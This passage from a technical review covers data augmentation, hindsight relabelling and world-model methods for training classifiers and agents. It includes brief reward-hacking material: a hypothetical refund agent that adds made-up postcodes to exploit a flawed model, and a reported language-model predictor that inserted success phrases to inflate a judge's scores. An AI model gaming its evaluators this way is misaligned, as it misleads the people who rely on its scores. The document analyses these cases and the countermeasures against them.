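A milder version of the classifier's failure on sixes occurs with ordinary photographs. Balestriero and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes, using random crops of increasing severity. The mildest setting kept whole pictures, and the most severe allowed crops as small as 8% of the picture. They averaged results over 20 networks at each setting. Overall accuracy rose with severity, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

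They also tested whether cropping had raised accuracy in each class, and rejected that hypothesis for 4.5% of classes at the 95% confidence level and 2.6% at the 99% level. With a thousand tests, chance could produce rejection rates of up to 5% and 1%, so the second figure is more persuasive. For two newer kinds of network, the rate at the 95% level was only 0.1% (ConvNeXt) and 1.0% (a vision transformer). When ordinary penalties on large coefficients were tested the same way, 30% of ResNet-50's classes failed. Any method that trades bias for variance evidently risks harming some classes more than others.

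Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Balestriero, later found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) that much of the apparent harm came from the labels. Many ImageNet pictures fit several labels, but the official set accepts only one. When the annotations accepted any plausible label, the 50 worst-affected classes lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy instead of 5. With these annotations, barn spider, the standard example of harm, did best under the most severe cropping.

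Some classes still lost accuracy, which Kirichenko and colleagues traced to altered examples from other classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". After training on enough of these, the network labels pictures of wheels as cars, for the same reason that the digit classifier labelled sixes as nines. Balestriero and colleagues had tried switching off augmentation for the classes that lost accuracy, without success. Adjusting it for the classes that the network wrongly predicted raised accuracy in the affected group by 2.5%.

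*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the investigation to methods that combine images, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that narrows the spread between classes on five datasets. An engineer who looks only at average accuracy, and not at each class, will miss these differences. For the refund agent, the equivalent check is to score requests with a shared name separately from those without one.

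### Mixing two examples

*Mixup* needs no list of safe changes. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two random training examples and blend both their inputs and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ  and  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.7, the first picture is a cat and the second a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a network that answers "90% cat" pays 0.76 on this example, while one that answers "70% cat" pays 0.61. The network learns to change its answer gradually from one example to the next.

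Mixup worked well in the standard tests of its day, even though no real photograph would look like its blend of cat and dog. It cut a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 improved by only 0.2 points in a short training run and 1.5 points in a longer one. Mixup helped most when many training labels were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the final error was 16.6% with ordinary training and 6.4% with mixup.

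Mixup doesn't help every network. On one-second recordings of spoken commands, it lowered the error of a large network from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of a small one from 10.3% to 11.3%. A small network has little capacity to memorise its examples, so it has less to gain from a method that discourages memorising.

Mixup's labels are also wrong wherever the true relationship between input and label isn't a straight line. If a car needs 40 metres to stop from 80 km/h and none from a standstill, it needs about 10 metres from 40 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Mixup would label the halfway case 20 metres. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that such errors can change the final model. Its example has two possible inputs, one with a positive label 1/4 of the time and the other 3/4 of the time. Without mixup, a logistic model,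 which fits an S-shaped curve, recovers both rates exactly. The mixup labels lie on a straight line between the two points, so the S-shaped curve that fits them best misses the true rates.

If the two inputs are equally common, the mixup optimum lowers the higher estimate only from 0.750 to about 0.748. A bias that small is easily worth accepting to reduce noise in a small dataset, but the error in the braking example would not be.

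### Making rare cases common

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique of 2002, also interpolates, but only between examples of a rare class. It takes a rare example x, picks one of the rare examples most similar to it, x′, and creates x + λ(x′ − x) with λ between 0 and 1. The new example keeps the rare label. Users typically repeat this until the rare class is as large as the common one.

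Suppose the shop wants to detect fraudulent refund requests and has 10,000 records, of which 200 are fraudulent. SMOTE adds 9,600 invented frauds to match the 9,800 honest requests. Assume in its favour that the invented frauds are distributed exactly like real ones. There are now 49 times as many frauds everywhere, so a well-fitted model multiplies the odds of fraud by 49 for every request:

| True risk of fraud | Risk estimated after SMOTE |
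|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 84% |

The ranking of requests hasn't changed, but the percentages are now useless as estimates of risk. If a missed fraud costs 100 and checking a request costs 2, the shop should check any request with a risk above 2%. If it applied that rule to the new estimates, it would check every request with a true risk above 0.04%, which is probably almost all of them.

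This is the wrong-frequency gap, which the shop can correct here by dividing the estimated odds by 49. But the corrected estimates leave the shop no better off than it was before using SMOTE. A strong classifier that estimates risks accurately from the original records can catch just as many frauds if the shop lowers its alarm threshold from 50% to 2%. SMOTE looks useful mainly when it is compared with an unmodified classifier left at its default threshold, which is a poor baseline for rare events. SMOTE may still help a weaker model, such as a straight-line classifier that can't fit every region well, because the model will fit the rare class more closely when there are more examples of it.

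The interpolated cases may also have the wrong label. If some frauds involve very small refunds and others very large ones, a case halfway between them is an ordinary refund labeled as fraud. SMOTE reduces this risk by interpolating between similar cases, but with only a handful of frauds on file, the most similar one may not be very similar. Zhang and colleagues also noted that mixup lost its advantage when they blended only examples with the same label, as SMOTE does.

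### Small edits that change the answer

The variant of the refund log with only one Maria Lopez was useful because a small change reversed the correct action. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected similar examples for film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to make positive IMDB reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

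The edits remove accidental associations between words and labels. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews learns to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers kept those words when they reversed a review's opinion, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the classifier has to rely on the words that express the opinion.

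Kaushik and colleagues compared training sets of equal size to test whether an edited review improves a model more than a new real one does. In the table, BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and the figures are percentages correct.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine, original reviews | Support vector machine, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews | BERT, Amazon reviews | BERT, Yelp reviews |
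|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| 1,700 original and their 1,700 edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 89.4 |

The large gains on edited reviews are weak evidence of transfer, because the same workers wrote the practice and test edits. The Amazon and Yelp results are much better evidence, because people wrote those reviews for other purposes. Edits helped BERT more there than the same number of new film reviews did. The edits helped four of the five kinds of model on Amazon and all five on Yelp and Twitter. On ordinary film reviews, they helped slightly less than new reviews did.

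The difference was larger in a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT trained on 1,670 real sentence pairs was 72.2% accurate on ordinary pairs. Adding 6,664 edited pairs raised its accuracy to 73.5%, while adding the same number of new real pairs raised it to 77.8%. Edits seem to be worth their cost only when deployment will differ from the training data in ways that break accidental associations. Each review took about five minutes to revise, and the whole project cost $10,778.

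Machines can write such edits at much lower cost. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to reverse each review's sentiment while rewriting more of the text than a minimal edit would. In some settings, these variants improved a classifier more than the human edits did. Freer edits add variety in wording, which a few thousand seeds may lack, though minimal edits better isolate what changed the answer.

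### Generated images against retrieved ones

A text-to-image model can change a seed image much more than a crop or a flip can, and it can also generate an image from only the name of a class. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, asked whether such images contribute anything beyond the photographs used to train the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images, so an engineer who needs a picture of an Airbus A320 can search that collection for a real one instead of generating it.

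Geng and colleagues built training sets both ways for five recognition tasks. For the generated sets, a language model wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion illustrated them. For the retrieved sets, they searched LAION-2B by caption or by similarity and removed duplicates of the test pictures. They kept the 30% of images in each set that best matched their labels, and used them to fine-tune CLIP, an image-recognition model that had itself trained on LAION-2B. These are the results for recognising aircraft models, after fitting a simple classifier on the task's own training photographs:

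| Images used to fine-tune CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Generation looks like a success when compared with adding no images, but it took about 33 generated aircraft images to match one real retrieved image. Aircraft was also the most favourable task for generation. On textures, accuracy rose up to 110,000 generated images and then fell, and on ImageNet, cars and flowers, generated images sometimes made CLIP worse than it was originally. Adding generated images to the full retrieved aircraft set also lowered accuracy. However, Geng and colleagues pooled the two sources without reporting a search for the best weight, and the waiting-time example showed how much harm equal weighting can do.

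Many of the generated pictures had errors that mattered. For example, an A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had a different number. To separate the effect of such errors from that of blurring and other generator artifacts, Geng and colleagues added noise to real photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which let them control how far each variant was from the original. Training on even slightly altered photographs lowered accuracy on aircraft. But heavily altered photographs that still had the right engines gave much higher accuracy than pictures generated from captions. The altered photographs replaced the originals, so the experiment shows how much alteration lowered accuracy, but not whether adding variants to the originals would have helped.

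These numbers come from early versions of Stable Diffusion, and later generators may get the number of engines right more often. The comparison is hard to repeat because it needs a generator whose training data are public, and Stable Diffusion 1.x was the only modern one at the time. Retrieval also fails when the public collection contains few useful images. Geng and colleagues cite a medical study in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images. A classifier trained on the adapted model's images beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION.

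## Reinterpreting a recorded episode with new goals or different actions

An engineer can reuse a recorded sequence of actions by changing the goal and keeping everything that happened, whereas cropping a photograph changes the example and keeps its label. If a robot missed its target, the recording is still a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended up. Changing the actions is harder, because someone then has to work out how the world would have responded.

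### Turning a failure into a success at something else

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) changes the goal of a recorded episode. The method trains a *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that a system uses to choose actions from what it observes. The policy also takes the goal as an input. Each move earns 0 if it meets the goal and −1 otherwise. Early in training, a policy that never reaches its goal gets only −1s, so the rewards don't show which moves were better.

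Suppose a robot starts in square (1,1) of a grid, with the column written first, and has four moves to reach (3,3). It wanders to (1,3) instead. The program stores the four moves as they happened, then stores them again with the goal changed to (1,3):

| Move | From | To | Reward, goal (3,3) | Reward, goal (1,3) | Value, goal (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1,1) | (2,1) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
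| Up | (2,1) | (2,2) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Left | (2,2) | (1,2) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Up | (1,2) | (1,3) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A move's value is its reward plus the value of the best known move from the next square, so the program fills in the last column from the bottom up. If another episode contains a move up from (1,1) to (1,2), that move is worth −1 for the goal (1,3), compared with −3 for the robot's detour, so the policy learns to go straight up.

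Relabelling is valid here because the goal affects what the robot does but not how the grid responds. The program also needs a way to compute the reward for any goal and to find a goal that a given square satisfies. *ACDER* (2020) lists four ways to pick the new goals and reports that the best is to draw four or eight of them from places the robot reached later in the same episode. With four, 80% of the stored moves have a new goal.

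Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a row of switches, where the program flips one switch per move to reach a random target pattern. Ordinary deep Q-learning solved the task with up to 13 switches. With relabelling, it solved the task with 50, which have about a quadrillion patterns. The program could have visited only a tiny fraction of these, but the same rule (flip a switch that differs from the target) works for every target, so what it learned from the goals it reached also applied to new ones.

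Other tasks are less uniform. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance. If reaching a room takes ten correct moves in a row, with four choices at each, random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts. Relabelling the failed attempts may teach the robot to navigate the corridor outside very well, but it can't supply examples from inside the room.

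Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push, slide and lift objects, and report that the policies worked on a physical arm without further training. But all the relabelled episodes came from the simulator, so the physical test mainly shows how well the simulator matched the real arm.

### Lucky outcomes and useless goals

Relabelling can mislead when the environment is random. Suppose a patch of ice lies between the robot and square B. The robot slides across to B one time in ten and into a ditch the other nine. A longer path always reaches B.

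The robot tries the ice 100 times while aiming for B, and the program stores four relabelled copies of each attempt. The ten slides that reach B add 40 successes at reaching B. The other 90 add 360 successes at reaching the ditch, and none of these copies is recorded as a failure to reach B. The records for B now contain 50 successes in 140 attempts, or 36% instead of 10%. If the robot had been aiming somewhere else in all 100 attempts, the only records for B would be the 40 relabelled successes, and the ice would appear to be a shortcut that always works.

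Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) call this danger "hindsight bias" in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. It arises because the program chooses the new goal after seeing the outcome. Choosing new goals at random would remove the bias, but most relabelled attempts would then be failures, which is the problem relabelling was meant to solve.

Relabelling the refund log as though the other Maria Lopez had asked for the money has the same weakness. It turns the log into a lucky success, like the earlier near miss, and rewards the same habit.

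Many relabelled goals are also ones nobody would set. If a robot knocks a box off the table, relabelling can turn the episode into a successful example of putting a box on the floor. Training on this example wastes practice, but it needn't teach the robot to drop boxes it has to deliver, because the policy's input includes the goal. The harm is greater if the goal is left out or is too vague to tell the two tasks apart.

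### Rewriting the runs of language agents

Changing the goal of a recorded conversation between a shop's agent and a customer is harder than changing the goal in a grid world, because the customer is part of the agent's environment and her replies depend on what she wants. A customer with a different goal would have used different words and answered the agent's questions differently, so an accurate relabelling would have to rewrite her side of the conversation too.

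*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a system in which a language model rewrites the agent's steps as well as the goal. The model reads a finished run, lists goals it can now work out how to achieve, and writes a short plan for each. In one run, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, so the model wrote directions to the star. ECHO keeps the shortest plan for each goal in a memory that the agent reads before later tasks, and the model's weights don't change.

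They tested ECHO with GPT-4o in ten text-based grid worlds, each with four objects spread over four rooms. The agent received 16 requests per world to fetch an object, and everything returned to its starting place between requests. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of ReAct, an agent that reasons before each action but learns nothing between requests, and 42% higher than that of the next best method. One competing system, AWM, writes plans only from successful runs. Giving AWM ECHO's rule of keeping the shortest plan helped only slightly, so most of ECHO's advantage probably came from the rewriting.

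A rewritten episode can contain impossible steps, unlike a relabelled one. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of the plans to follow, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. Two of the six failures happened because the plan contained impossible steps, and the other four because the agent departed from the plan. The agent might have reached the goal without a plan in some of the 34 cases, but errors in the plans were at least uncommon in this small world.

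The results were weaker on 248 questions about five simulated organisations, where the agent had to find out which colleagues had the answer. ECHO was more accurate than ReAct and used about 1.6 fewer messages per question. But Reflexion, which only writes general notes on what went wrong, was the most accurate.

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, keep the failed run unchanged and rewrite the task. A language model describes a task that the agent's behaviour would have solved, and the agent then attempts that task from scratch. This turns about half of the failing runs into passing ones. The new attempt shows that the agent can do the new task, but not that the task is worth doing. The benchmarks have no answer key for invented tasks, so the figure depends on how well the system grades them.

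BREW distils the runs into a searchable library of written recipes. With 20 to 30 training tasks per benchmark, it raised success rates as follows:

| Benchmark | Agent without memory | Agent with BREW |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer tasks), with o3 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 56.6% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 48.5% |

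Two other memory systems did worse than no memory in seven of eight comparisons, so not just any memory system would produce these gains. But the gains come from all of BREW, including a resource-intensive search for the best wording of each recipe, so they don't show how much the relabelled tasks contributed.

### The same current, a different heading

The shop can't use relabelling to find out what would have happened if the agent had asked for an order number. This is a *counterfactual* question about one particular episode, and answering it requires inferring the chance factors from what was observed, changing the action, and then predicting the outcome under those same factors.

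A boat's engine moves it 100 metres in a minute. The boat heads east from (0, 0) for one minute and ends up at (110, −30), 110 metres east and 30 metres south of its start. The engine moved it by (100, 0), so an unseen current must have moved it by (10, −30). If the boat had headed north instead, the engine would have moved it by (0, 100), and the same current would have brought it to (10, 70).

A *world model*, which learns to predict what an environment will do after an action, normally averages over all the currents it has met. If the average current is 20 metres east, the model predicts (20, 100) for the northern heading and misses by about 32 metres. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows how to correct such a model without retraining it. If μ(a) is its prediction for action a, the estimate for another action a′ is

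observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a).

For the boat, this gives (110, −30) + (20, 100) − (120, 0) = (10, 70), which is correct. The observed outcome already includes the effect of the actual current, so the model is needed only for the effect of changing the heading.

This requires an assumption that ordinary logs cannot confirm. Suppose a boat ends up ten metres north of its course half the time and ten metres south the other half, whether it heads east or west. The cause may be a current that runs north or south at random, or a faulty rudder that pulls the boat to its left or right at random. Both produce the same logs. But if an eastbound boat drifted north, the same current would have pushed it north on a westward trip, while the same rudder fault would have pushed it south. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that neither more data nor a more accurate predictor can settle such questions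 without other knowledge of the system.

The formula assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and a current. If they do, the error is small over short periods. It grows when the alternative headings would have taken the boat into different currents.

The formula can do worse than an ordinary prediction if the disturbance scales the action. Suppose a worn engine delivers 80% of the commanded distance on average but only 60% today. A command to go 100 metres forward moves the boat 60 metres, so a command to reverse by 100 would have moved it to −60. The ordinary prediction is −80, which is off by 20 metres. The formula gives 60 − 80 − 80 = −100, which is off by 40. In a simulated robot hand with this kind of fault, an ordinary predictor explained about 41% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes, while the corrected predictor, working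 on image features, explained at most 11%. Collisions cause a similar problem because a small change in the command can determine whether two objects touch.

### What hindsight is good for

*Counterfactual World Models* also tests whether the corrected predictions lead to better decisions. After one move under a hidden disturbance, a planner receives a goal that a different command would have reached and must find such a command. The simulator then replays the same event with the planner's choice. The ranges cover five simulated environments and two image encoders:

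| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learned predictor | 9–25% |
| True simulator, disturbance unknown | 14–23% |
| Counterfactual world model | 35–69% |
| True simulator, disturbance known | 100% |

Here, observing one outcome helped more than knowing the physics perfectly without that observation. But the test replays the event the planner has just seen, so it does not measure transfer to new cases. When the same fault persisted over three further moves, the correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each move had a new disturbance, the correction changed success by between −4 and +6 percentage points. When there was no disturbance, it made replanning worse by 4 to 15 points.

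The best action in hindsight can therefore be the wrong one to learn. Someone who loses a lottery can correctly work out that ticket 4711 would have won, but that is no reason to buy it next week. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using counterfactuals only for comparison. Its method makes an action more likely if it scored better than the alternatives would have under the same luck.

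The main test was the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. Suppose the agent usually passes 8 obstacles but passes 12 on an easy stretch. An ordinary comparison rates its actions as good, but the counterfactual comparison rates them as bad if a different choice on the same stretch would have led to 14. Over many episodes the luck averages out, so the agent learns what works in general.

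This use is also less sensitive to the ambiguity between the current and the rudder. Kim and colleagues prove that learning moves in the correct direction on average under any account of the chance factors, provided the account reproduces the environment's true probabilities. Among such accounts, a poor choice only makes learning noisier. The guarantee requires exact counterfactuals under the chosen account, so errors in a learned model still introduce bias.

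For the game, they trained an image-generating world model on ordinary play. To see what would have happened under a different action, they recovered the random input that would make the model produce the observed frame, then ran the model again with the same input and the new action. The resulting agents hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents that learned from freshly imagined futures. But collision rates varied by about 14 points between runs with the ordinary model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain with fifteen runs per method.

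Neither group checked its counterfactuals or plans outside simulation. Every environment in *Counterfactual World Models* is simulated, and Kim and colleagues used the game and two artificial decision problems. A physical test is hard because checking what the boat would have done requires sending it out twice into exactly the same current. A disturbance that lasts for two attempts, such as a miscalibrated motor, would allow one.

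### Recombining parts of different episodes

Combining parts of two recorded episodes can sometimes produce a new one without any need to predict the outcome. For example, a two-armed robot might lift a cup with its left arm in one recording and open a drawer with its right arm in another. If the arms are too far apart to affect each other, the left arm and cup from the first recording and the right arm and drawer from the second form a valid new episode. Pitis and colleagues call this method *counterfactual data augmentation* (CoDA).

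With n recorded steps and m independent parts, there are nᵐ combinations, so ten steps with two arms give 100. These still contain only ten movements of each arm, which limits the new information, as the T/k term did for the waiting times. The combinations help by training the policy on arrangements of the two arms that never occurred in the recording. Pitis and colleagues report that CoDA significantly improved learning in tasks with this structure, including some where the agent had only a fixed set of recordings. They treat goal relabelling as a special case of CoDA, since the goal is a part of the episode that never affects the physics.

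Parts swapped between recordings must be independent in the originals and remain so after the swap. In billiards, the program must reject a ball that was hitting another in the recording, and any combination that puts two balls in the same place. Pitis and colleagues trained a network to detect when objects interact. If it misses a contact, the agent practises on scenarios where balls pass through each other.

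Physically valid episodes can also be generated at unrealistic frequencies. If the left arm always holds a bowl while the right arm pours, swapping halves between episodes will often produce pouring onto the table. The shop would have a similar problem if it combined one customer's message with another's account, since "my order to Leeds" doesn't match an account in Cardiff.

### Going back and trying again

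A system that can return to an earlier point doesn't have to infer the chance factors. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) have a language model review its own run, pick the step where it went wrong and write itself a hint. The program resets the environment, replays the original actions up to that step, then shows the model the hint and lets it choose again. The environment responds to the new action, so the system doesn't have to predict the consequences.

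The program removes the hint and trains the model to choose the revised action from the original history alone. In the refund case, the hint might be "the search returned two customers, so ask for an order number". After training, the model should ask for an order number whenever it sees two records. Training also includes ordinary successful runs so that the model keeps its existing skills.

Ge and colleagues started from models already trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewards only final success. They measured success in one attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts. The results are for Qwen2.5 models, with 72 billion parameters for CodeContests and 7 billion for the rest:

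| Task | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, with distillation | 128 attempts, GRPO | 128 attempts, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 67.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 69.5% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments in text) | 27.2% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 58.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
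| CodeContests (programming) | 20.5% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 47.9% |

The models solved a wider range of problems when given many tries, but their first attempts became less reliable on three of the five tasks. This matters for a task like issuing refunds, where a shop can't make 128 attempts and keep the best one. Alternating distillation with further GRPO training worked better, raising one-attempt success to 78.7% on Sokoban and 74.3% on WebShop, compared with 70.7% and 71.2% for the same number of extra GRPO steps alone. The comparison somewhat favours the alternating version, because it also had the extra practice from the distillation rounds.

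On ScienceWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 59.3% of tasks within 128 attempts when trained only on successful runs, and 62.0% when also trained on the revised actions. Its one-attempt success rate hardly changed.

Removing the hint works only if the original history contains enough information to justify the revised action. Suppose the hint is "the right customer was the second one", which was revealed only by the failed first payment. Training on the revised action without the hint then teaches the model to take the last record, and filtering for successful branches would not remove such examples.

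Ge and colleagues name two other limits: the feedback must be informative, and the environment must be replayable. The shop could restore a copy of its database to the moment before the refund, but it couldn't do the same with the customer, so a simulation would have to supply any reply to the agent's new question.

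## Imagining what would have followed: learned models of an environment

A world model could generate Maria Lopez's reply to the question the agent never asked her, and then predict what would follow. Many invented continuations can therefore start from one recorded step.

### Practising between real steps

Sutton described the basic loop in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). An agent takes a step in the real environment, learns from the result and uses it to update a world model. Before the next real step, it selects states it has already visited, picks an action in each, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and learns from the prediction as though it had happened.

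Suppose a robot reaches a goal in 20 moves and gets a reward only at the end. After the first walk, a simple learner that updates one move at a time credits only the last move, because every earlier move led to a square that had no estimated value yet. The robot would have to walk the path about 20 times before the first move gained any value. With Dyna, it can walk the path once and then pass the value back to the start using steps predicted by its learned model.

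This works even if the model merely stores the recorded moves, though the predicted steps then only replace real ones and add no information. A model adds information when it predicts the outcome of moves nobody has tried, but those predictions can also be wrong. Dyna corrects some of these mistakes automatically. If the model wrongly predicts a gap in a wall, the policy steers the agent into the wall, and the collision corrects the model. But if the model wrongly predicts a wall where there is a gap, the policy isn't trained to go there, and the mistake can last indefinitely.

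### Short branches from real states

Long continuations are less reliable than short ones. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error spoils everything after it, 82% of ten-step continuations are free of error, but only 36% of fifty-step ones are.

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues therefore start from many recorded states and predict only a few steps from each. At the same 2% error rate, a fifty-step continuation contains on average 31 steps before any error, while ten five-step branches contain 47 in total. Even a single recorded episode of fifty steps provides fifty places to branch from.

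The drawback is that the recorded states come from the old policy, and a better policy may lead somewhere else. Janner and colleagues derived a bound that includes both effects. With its terms combined, it is

real return ≥ predicted return − 2r[γᵏc/(1 − γ)² + ke/(1 − γ)].

The return is the total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The largest reward for one step is r, and each branch is k steps long. The change in policy, c, is the total variation distance between the new policy's choices and the old one's. The model error, e, is the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states, measured in the states the new policy visits. Longer branches shrink the first term and increase the second.

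Lengthening a branch from k to k + 1 steps improves the bound only if γᵏc > e, where c is the change in policy and e is the model's error. If e is larger than c, the bound is best with no predicted steps. With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the best length is 32 steps for a model error of 0.02, 14 steps for 0.05 and 5 steps for 0.08.

Only the shape of the bound is useful here. In the last of those cases the penalty is about 78r, while the return cannot exceed 20r, so the bound guarantees nothing. Computing it also requires knowing the model's error in states the old policy did not visit. A more cautious version, which uses only the error on recorded states, always gives its best guarantee at zero predicted steps. Janner and colleagues chose the more optimistic version after their measurements showed that, when the model had plenty of data, its error grew slowly as the policy changed.

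Their experiments used simulated robots, so the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator. On a four-legged robot, their method did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC, a standard method without a world model, did after 3 million. By the measure from the first part of this report, the predictions saved 2.7 million environment steps. SAC learned only slightly faster when it made a similar number of updates per step, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

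They also varied the length of the branches in tests with a one-legged hopping robot. The best schedule lengthened them from 1 step to 15 during training, but branches of a single step kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps did worse, and branches of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from.

### When the policy finds the model's mistakes

The 2% calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but training makes actions more common when the model predicts a high reward for them, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 1.5 on average. With a hundred actions it will be 2.5, so searching over more actions tends to find larger overestimates.

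Suppose the shop trains a model of its customer search tool on logs in which hardly anyone searched by name and postcode together. The model returns a single record whenever a search includes a postcode. During rehearsal, the agent discovers that adding any postcode, even a made-up one, makes the second Maria Lopez disappear, and it gets full marks for paying without asking a question. The model's error would have affected very few of the logged searches, but it now affects every practice run. In the real shop, a search with a made-up postcode finds nobody or the wrong person.

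Janner and colleagues compared the reward that the model predicted for a trained hopping policy with the reward it earned in the simulator, and found no sign that the policy was exploiting the model's errors. Short branches give a policy little room to build on an error, and regular steps in the environment expose the errors it does use, but an agent that practises entirely inside a model has neither protection.

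A policy can exploit a learned judge in the same way. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a language model to predict how software would respond to an agent, and had another language model score the predictions. The predictor learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making it more accurate. The team then hid the predictor's reasoning from the judge, required exact matches where only one response was possible, and gave checks by ordinary programs a tenth of the weight in the reward.

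### Language models that play the environment

An agent that works with software receives text from its environment, such as search results, order records and error messages. A language model can write plausible versions of these because its training text contains many examples. Several groups now use a language model to simulate the environment while they train an agent, then test the agent in what they call the real environment.

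That environment is nearly always a benchmark. WebShop and ALFWorld are the simulated shop and household from Ge and colleagues' tests. WebArena consists of working websites that researchers host themselves, and in τ²-Bench another language model plays the customer. The tests therefore show whether practice in an environment improvised by a language model carries over to a more consistent program, and this is a weaker test than live use.

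Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce DreamGym in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on recorded runs (3,600 for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena), to which a stronger model had added an explanation of each step's result. To simulate a step, the fine-tuned model reads the task, the history and a few similar recorded steps, reasons about the agent's action, and writes the next state. It also judges whether the agent has succeeded, so no independent verifier checks the reward. The same model writes variations of existing tasks, favouring those on which the agent succeeds about half the time.

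The table gives success rates averaged over three small language models and, except in the first row, two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Training | Benchmark steps used | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded runs | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
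| DreamGym, then the benchmark | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The zero in the third row does not count the recorded runs used to build the simulator. On WebShop, rehearsal alone came close to full training in the benchmark and did far better than imitation. On ALFWorld, it did worse than training in the benchmark in all six comparisons, and on average it did no better than imitating the recordings.

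On WebArena, which looks like the clearest success, the gains are about 4 to 13 extra tasks out of 165, and the competing method ran under poor conditions. Chen and colleagues could run only four copies of the websites at once, some runs failed to execute, and the benchmark graded some tasks incorrectly. They write that success rates on WebArena exceed 30% after DreamGym training, but their own results range from 9.1% to 14.5%. A relative improvement of more than 30% over the baselines would fit those results.

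Rehearsal followed by 5,000 benchmark steps beat 80,000 benchmark steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons. This fits Li and Zou's finding that real data can remove a generator's mistakes if it comes last. But the comparisons don't include an agent trained on 5,000 benchmark steps alone, so it is unclear how much the rehearsal contributed.

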